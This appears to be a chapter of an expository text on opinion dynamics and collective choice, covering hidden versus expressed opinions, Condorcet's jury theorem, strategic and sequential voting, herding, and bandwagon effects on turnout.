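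Hidden opinions always delay consensus, because an opinion that nobody expresses in public can return when someone who privately holds it voices it and others copy her. If people copy, externalize and internalize opinions at equal rates, a large population takes 2.4 times as long to agree as in the ordinary voter model. If they internalize only a quarter as often as they copy or externalize, it takes 7.8 times as long. *Opinion Dynamics in Two-Layer Networks with Hypocrisy* (2023) extends the model to different network structures.

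In a large population, E and V become nearly equal long before consensus. People still hide their opinions, but about as many hide A as hide B. With equal rates and an even split, one person in six is hiding her opinion at any moment, yet the share of people who express each opinion publicly is almost the same as the share who hold it privately.

### When a group has to be unanimous

This match between the two shares disappears when people respond to groups. Jędrzejewski and colleagues gave each person in the q-voter model a private and an expressed opinion, which the person updates one after the other. The order affects how many people hide their opinions, but not how many express or privately hold each one. *Competition between private and expressed opinions in binary choice* (Kamińska, Nowak and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to choose an order by updating only one of the two opinions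 each time. Its *α-EPO model* (EPO for expressed and private opinions) repeats the following steps, where η is the probability of independence.

1. Pick a person at random. With probability α she reconsiders her private opinion, and otherwise she reconsiders what she expresses.
2. If she is reconsidering her private opinion, then with probability η she acts independently and settles it by a coin toss. Otherwise she looks at what q random others express, and may adopt their opinion if they all agree.
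3. If she is reconsidering what she expresses, then with probability η she acts independently and says what she thinks. Otherwise she looks at q others. If she has been sincere, she changes what she says only when all of them express the opposite (compliance). If she has been hiding her opinion, she reveals it when at least one of them expresses it (disinhibitory contagion).

The model has two versions, which differ in step 2. In the first, a unanimous group can change a person's mind whatever she is currently saying, so she may privately agree with the group while still contradicting it aloud. *Impact of Cognitive Dissonance on Social Hysteresis* (Kamińska and Sznajd-Weron, 2024) introduced the second version, which rules this out by letting a group change her mind only if she is already saying what it says. People therefore come to believe what they have been expressing.

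The parameter α controls how often people reconsider their private opinions compared with how often they reconsider the opinions they express, not how easily a group persuades them. In the first version, α has no effect on the long-run shares as long as it is between 0 and 1. The following shares are for groups of four (q = 4) in a large population that starts with a majority for A.

| Independence (η) | Express A | Privately favour A |
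|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 95% |
| 20% | 97% | 89% |
| 30% | 88% | 79% |
| Above 36% | 50% | 50% |

With a single opinion per person, the same 30 per cent level of independence led to an even split. Majorities are more durable here because when an independent person reconsiders what she expresses, she states her private opinion instead of tossing a coin.

α does not change these shares, but it affects how many people hide their opinions. At η = 0.2, 8 per cent do so when α = 0.1 and 13 per cent when α = 0.9. People who often change their minds without changing what they say are more likely to be saying something they no longer believe.

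In the second version, the starting point can decide the outcome. With q = 4, η = 0.2 and α = 0.5, a population that starts at A keeps a majority, with 93 per cent expressing A and 83 per cent privately favouring it. A population that starts evenly split stays that way, because a group that happens to agree on A cannot win over anyone who is saying B. Raising α to 0.9 increases the majority slightly, to 95 and 86 per cent. It also raises the independence needed to keep an even split stable from about 10 to about 20 per cent, so the starting point matters over a narrower range.

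This effect of α depends on how many people each person knows. Kamińska and colleagues find that when people have only five neighbours on average, a higher α can widen that range instead. With so few neighbours, the starting point matters for groups of four or five only if α is large enough.

### When the two layers disagree

In both versions, expressed opinions stop shifting overall when

V = [E - (1 - η)E^q] / [1 - (1 - η)(E^q + (1 - E)^q)].

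If E is above one half, this puts V between one half and E. Any lasting majority is therefore larger in public than in private, but it favours the same option in both. Kamińska and colleagues describe the gap as pluralistic ignorance. The model can explain only part of pluralistic ignorance, because the people in it have no beliefs about what others privately think.

The equation also implies that the situation in Kuran's example, where most people publicly support what most privately oppose, cannot last. In the α-EPO model, one dissenting voice in a group is enough for a person to reveal her opinion, however many people disagree with her. In Kuran's account, people wait until the opposition is large enough to make up for the reputation they would lose. Whether a hidden majority can last therefore depends on whether people need one ally or many before they speak out. Asch's students erred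 much less often when they had a single ally, but they did not face a punishment such as prison for giving the right answer.

### What a public consensus can tell an observer

An observer who sees 95 people in a hundred support a government cannot tell from that count whether all 95 are sincere or whether some are hiding their views, as in Kuran's example. Years of calm are not much better evidence, because the society in Kuran's example also stays calm until something raises expected opposition to 8 per cent.

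A secret ballot would reveal that eighty people prefer the opposition, but not how close they are to acting on that preference. If the fifteen people at 0.92 were at 0.8 instead, the ballot would give the same result, but expected opposition would have to reach 15 per cent, instead of 8, to bring down the government. To judge how stable a consensus is, an observer also needs to know how strongly people hold their private opinions and how many others must speak out before they will.

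The Saudi experiment does not show whether correcting beliefs can start such a cascade, which would require other families to notice that more women were working and to respond. Each man saw the true figure on his own phone, and the researchers measured what he and his wife did next, not whether their neighbours followed.

A consensus that began as compliance can also become sincere. In the concealed voter model, when everyone expresses A, a person who privately favours B will eventually either say so (externalize) or come to believe in A (internalize). If people externalize four times as often as they internalize, one in five such people will come to believe in A before expressing B. An observer who sees only what people express cannot detect this change.

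## Voting when voters want to be right and to be with the winner

In an election, everyone gets the option with the most votes, including the people who voted against it, whereas a diner in the restaurant queue eats where she chooses. A voter therefore has to consider when her vote could change the result, as well as which option is better. She may also enjoy having voted for the winner.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

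The French mathematician Condorcet argued in 1785 that a group can be far more reliable than its members if it decides by majority vote. His jury theorem assumes that one of two options is better for everyone, that each voter picks it with the same probability p, above one half, and that voters err independently. If the number of voters is odd, to avoid ties, and at least three, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the group grows.

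With 11 voters and p = 0.6, the majority is right if at least six voters are. The probability of exactly k right votes is

C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11 - k),

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of 11. Adding this up from k = 6 to k = 11 gives about 75 per cent. With 101 voters it is about 98 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the premises. If p is 0.4 instead of 0.6, the majority of 11 is right only 25 per cent of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further. If all 11 take their opinion from the same newspaper, their majority is no more reliable than the newspaper.

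People who copy one another also lose most of the accuracy that a larger group would otherwise gain. In the restaurant queue with p = 0.6, the herd is right only about 69 per cent of the time, however many people join it.

### A vote matters only when it is decisive

The theorem also assumes that people vote *sincerely*, for the option that their own evidence favours. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, showed that sincere voting often isn't rational, even when everyone wants the same thing and votes at the same time, without seeing anyone else's vote.

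A vote is *pivotal* if it changes the result, which under majority rule happens only when the other votes are evenly split. A voter can therefore ignore every other case and ask which option would be better if the others had split evenly. That split is evidence about which option is better, because the others' votes depend on what they know.

Suppose a committee of three initially considers A and B equally likely to be better. Each member privately runs a test that points to A 90 per cent of the time if A is better, but also 40 per cent of the time if B is better. A member whose test points to A would be 69 per cent sure of A on that evidence alone. But if the other two vote by their tests and split, one of their tests pointed to A and the other to B. The three results together give odds on A of (9/4)² × (1/6), or about 0.84 to 1, so she should vote for B.

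If all three reasoned this way, nobody would use a test, so that is not a solution either. In one equilibrium, one member always votes for B and the other two follow their tests. The committee is then right 82.5 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent if all three follow their tests, because the fixed vote for B corrects for a test that points to A too readily.

The problem disappears when signals are equally accurate in both directions, both options are equally likely to be right at the outset, and a simple majority decides. A vote is then decisive only when the other votes are evenly split and cancel out, so each person should follow her own signal. Condorcet's 11 voters can therefore be both sincere and rational.

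Unanimity rules are much further from this balance. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, studied juries that convict only if every juror votes guilty. Suppose there are 12 jurors, each with a signal that is right with probability 0.7. Guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, and the jurors want to convict whenever guilt is more likely than not. A juror's vote matters only if the other 11 all vote guilty. If the others voted on their own signals, a juror with a signal of innocence would conclude that, whenever her vote matters, there are 11 signals of guilt against her one, so she would vote guilty too.

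Jurors know that others reason like this, so a guilty vote becomes weaker evidence of guilt. In the symmetric equilibrium, jurors with a signal of innocence still vote guilty 82 per cent of the time. The jury convicts an innocent defendant 21 per cent of the time and acquits a guilty one 48 per cent of the time. Eleven jurors deciding by simple majority would make each mistake only 8 per cent of the time. A larger jury is more likely to convict an innocent defendant here, since three jurors under the unanimity rule would do so only 14 per cent of the time.

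Real jurors talk before they vote. If they all want the same verdict and trust one another, they can share their evidence. The calculation is more relevant to large elections, where voters can't do this.

### When voters see earlier votes

Suppose the 11 voters with p = 0.6 now vote one after another, and everyone sees the earlier votes. Two early votes for A need not start a cascade, although they would be enough to start one in the restaurant queue. Dekel and Piccione (2000) proved this in *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections*. If everyone uses the same strategy in an equilibrium of the simultaneous vote, and that strategy depends on their signals, it remains an equilibrium when people vote in any order and see the earlier votes.

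The first five voters have all chosen A, but the sixth voter's signal favours B. A diner in her position would join them. But A needs only one more vote, so she can change the result only if all five people after her vote for B. If the other ten voters follow their signals, that means five signals for A and five for B, and her own signal makes it six for B. She should therefore vote for B, as she would have done without seeing the earlier votes. Those votes make A look better, but they don't change what would be true if her vote were decisive.

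The proof relies on voters being interchangeable. If some have better evidence than others, it matters who voted for which option, and an equilibrium of simultaneous voting may no longer be one when people vote in sequence. It may also fail with three or more options, because a vote can then be decisive in several ways and early votes show which of them is likely. But under a unanimity rule, the order of voting makes no difference even if voters differ, since a vote is decisive only when everyone else votes yes.

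Dekel and Piccione also warn that an election can look like a cascade without being one. Suppose a proposal needs eight votes out of 11, although the voters want it to pass whenever the evidence favours it at all. If all 11 follow their own signals, the group decides correctly only 63 per cent of the time, because good proposals usually fall short of eight votes. If seven follow their signals and the other four always vote yes, the proposal passes when at least four of the seven signals favour it, and the group is right 71 per cent of the time. If those four vote last, an observer would see a run of identical votes that ignore private evidence, but the four would have voted yes even without seeing the earlier votes.

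Voting in turn can even do better than voting at once, if people use early votes as a code. Suppose three people vote on a proposal that needs two votes to pass but is worth passing only if all three have good signals. The first voter votes yes if her signal is bad and no if it is good. If she votes yes, the others both vote no. If she votes no, they follow their own signals. The proposal then passes exactly when all three signals are good, which no simultaneous vote can achieve.

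### An equilibrium with herding

Ali and Kartik (2011) showed in *Herding with Collective Preferences* that the same sequential election also has an equilibrium in which people herd. Each voter uses the earlier votes and her own signal to judge which option is better, and votes for it as if only her own choice mattered. If all signals are equally accurate and both options are equally likely to be better at the start, a herd begins once one option leads by two votes.

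The third voter, who has seen two votes for A, has no reason to vote for B even if her signal favours it, because she expects later voters to choose A whatever their signals and to ignore a single vote for B. The sixth voter in the earlier example voted against the majority because she expected later voters to use their signals. Voters have the same preferences and information in both equilibria, but they expect later voters to behave differently.

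Ali and Kartik show that a second voter whose signal agrees with a first vote for A gains nothing by voting for B. A vote for A starts a herd on only two signals, while a vote for B would keep people using their own evidence for longer. If he votes for B, the worst case for A is that later voters see a lead of two for B and herd on it. One of those votes for B is his own false one, and once he corrects for it the signals are evenly balanced, so A is still as good a choice as B. Every other outcome favours A, so a false vote can never move the result in a direction he would want.

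For the standard example with p = 0.6, the two equilibria make the majority right with the following probabilities.

| Number of voters | Everyone follows her own signal | Voters follow any lead of two |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | 65% |
| 11 | 75% | 69% |
| 101 | 98% | 69% |

Ali and Kartik's result needs three main assumptions. Everyone must prefer that others vote for the better option, and nobody may value agreement for its own sake. All voters must share one threshold, the probability at which they would be indifferent between the options. The accuracy of signals must be common knowledge. Within these limits, some voters may care only about who wins, and others about having voted for the right candidate themselves.

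Economists disagree about which equilibrium describes real elections. Dekel and Piccione doubt that cascades explain what happens in American primaries, where states vote in turn. They point out that voters can also ignore their evidence in a simultaneous election, and see no reason why this should be more likely when people vote in turn. Ali and Kartik reply that herding needs no complicated reasoning about decisive votes, so even naive voters could herd. This is a fair point, since most people would be unlikely to think of the sixth voter's argument for supporting B after five votes for A.

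Laboratory evidence doesn't settle the question. *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) reports that an experiment by Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey with three voters found no sign that later voters ignored their private information to join a bandwagon. But with three voters, a lead of two decides the election. The two equilibria therefore predict the same votes until the result is certain, as the first row of the table suggests, and testing between them requires larger groups.

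### A wish to vote for the winner

Neither model includes a desire to be on the winning side. Callander (2007) adds one in *Bandwagons and Momentum in Sequential Voting*. His voters resemble the conformists in the equation for the average choice, except that they also want the better candidate to win.

A small calculation shows how strong such a wish can be in a large electorate. Suppose a voter gains 1 if the better candidate wins and J if she has voted for the winner. Let δ be the chance that her vote is decisive and μ the probability that B is better if it is. Let a be the chance that A wins whatever she does, and b the chance that B does. She votes for B if

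δ(2μ - 1) > J(a - b).

The left side is the benefit of choosing the better candidate, and the right side is the disadvantage of probably voting for the loser. When everyone follows their signals and p = 0.6, δ, the probability that one vote decides the election, is about 0.2 with 11 voters, 0.01 with 101 and one in 29 billion with 1,001. In a large simultaneous election with a clear favourite, even a very weak wish to vote for the winner therefore outweighs a strong private belief that the other candidate is better.

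Callander finds an equilibrium of the sequential election in which a bandwagon is certain to start. Unlike a cascade, it may take more than one or two favourable votes to start, and the amount of private information that voters use varies as voting proceeds. Each voter has some chance of being decisive even in an infinite population, which gives her a reason to care about who ought to win. Once a bandwagon has started, however, people may vote for the leader against their own evidence, even if the result is no longer in doubt.

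Callander concludes that simultaneous voting is better in tight races and sequential voting in lopsided ones. The calculation suggests that in a tight simultaneous race, the wish to back the winner gives voters little reason to ignore their own signals, because nobody knows who will win. In a lopsided one, everyone has a reason to vote for the favourite, so votes may not reflect private evidence. If people vote in turn, early voters can start a bandwagon, so their votes have a real chance of deciding the result.

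### Turnout when the result is already known

France provides an unusual test of what people do when they know who has won. Before 2005, its territories in the Caribbean, the Americas and French Polynesia voted on the same Sunday as the mainland, but their polls closed later because of the time difference. At 8 p.m. in Paris, when it was 2 p.m. or earlier in most of these territories, French television announced estimates that were typically within 0.3 percentage points of each candidate's final share. The territories had only about 1.5 per cent of the electorate, so they could hardly ever change the result. A reform that took effect in 2005 moved their vote to Saturday.

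Morton and colleagues compared them with French territories further east, which had always voted before the mainland result was known.

| Average turnout in presidential elections | 2002 | 2007 | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western territories | 46% | 65% | +19 |
| Eastern territories | 55% | 64% | +9 |

Knowing the result lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points in the main estimate, and by between 6 and 18 points in versions of the analysis with more elections or different controls. Parliamentary elections provide a check, because voters choose a local representative and the mainland result doesn't decide who wins. The reform had no clear effect on turnout in those elections, although the simplest comparison is too imprecise to rule out a fairly large one.

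The fall in turnout is what one would expect if people vote to affect the result. But 46 per cent still voted in 2002, when most of them probably knew they couldn't affect it. Many must have had another reason, such as a sense of duty or, as in Callander's model, the wish to vote for the winner.

In 2017, Belgian and Swiss media published exit polls while people in France were still voting. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* compares turnout across times of day, the two rounds and earlier elections, and finds that it fell by 3 to 4 percentage points after publication. A smaller effect is not surprising, since many people had already voted by then.

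### Changed votes or changed turnout

A candidate can gain from a bandwagon even if no voter switches sides. Suppose 55 out of 100 voters prefer A and 45 prefer B. When they learn that A is winning, 10 per cent of A's supporters and 30 per cent of B's stay at home. A's share of the vote rises from 55 to 61 per cent.

Morton and colleagues looked for a bandwagon effect by comparing the leader's margin on the mainland with the same candidate's margin in the western territories. Before the reform, each extra point of mainland lead was associated with a lead about 1.2 points larger in the west. Afterwards, it was associated with a lead about 4 points smaller. They read the change as evidence that people had been more likely to vote for the announced winner before the reform, but they can't tell whether voters switched sides or the loser's supporters stayed at home.

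Even the existence of the bandwagon is much less certain than the fall in turnout. With ordinary standard errors, the change in slope is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The later slope also depends on only four mainland results, from the two rounds in 2007 and the two in 2012. The conservative Nicolas Sarkozy led in 2007 and the socialist François Hollande led by a smaller margin in 2012, so a preference for the left in the western territories could by itself produce a negative slope.

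Laboratory elections can isolate turnout by giving each person a fixed preference and making it costly to vote. *Bandwagons in Costly Elections* discusses an experiment by Agranov and co-authors, published in 2018, that found bandwagons in turnout, although the larger side's supporters might have been expected to leave the voting to one another, which would help the smaller side. Agranov and co-authors attributed the bandwagons to the satisfaction of voting for a winner and argued that loss aversion, the tendency to mind losses more than one values equal gains, could not explain them. *Bandwagons in Costly Elections* argues that loss aversion could explain them after all. If it is right, bandwagons in turnout need not mean that people enjoy siding with the winner.

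Changes in opinion polls are better evidence of changed minds, since people can answer a poll without going out to vote. In *Momentum and Social Learning in Presidential Primaries*, Knight and Schiff (2007) studied daily polls during the 2004 Democratic primaries. In their model, people in later states are unsure how good the candidates are and try to infer from early results what earlier voters knew. A candidate gains momentum by doing better than expected rather than just by winning, because later voters learn nothing new from an expected win. John Kerry unexpectedly won early states and then took support from Howard Dean, who had begun with a strong lead.

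This pattern fits learning well, but a surprise win also makes a candidate more likely to win the nomination, so voters who simply wanted to back the winner would have moved to Kerry too. With several candidates in the race, some may also have left a favourite who no longer had a chance. The polls are better evidence that early results changed people's intentions than of why they did.

Survey experiments avoid some of these problems by controlling what people see. Dahlgaard and colleagues, in *How election polls shape voting behaviour*, used a nationally representative sample in Denmark, where many parties compete and seats are proportional to votes. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* also reports a survey experiment. People who learned that a party was gaining became more likely to say they would vote for it, and news of a gain had a stronger effect than news of a loss. Since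 participants only state how they would vote, the effect is on choice, not turnout, and it may not last until election day.

Morton and Ou (2015), in *What motivates bandwagon voting behavior*, tried to separate a simple desire to support a winner from concern for other people's payoffs. They found the simple desire mainly when participants knew how votes had divided in previous elections but individual choices were private. It disappeared when votes were public. Fear of disapproval should have made participants more likely to follow the majority in public, as it did for Asch's students, who conformed more when they answered aloud. People may therefore still enjoy voting for a winner when a secret ballot frees them from pressure to agree with their neighbours.
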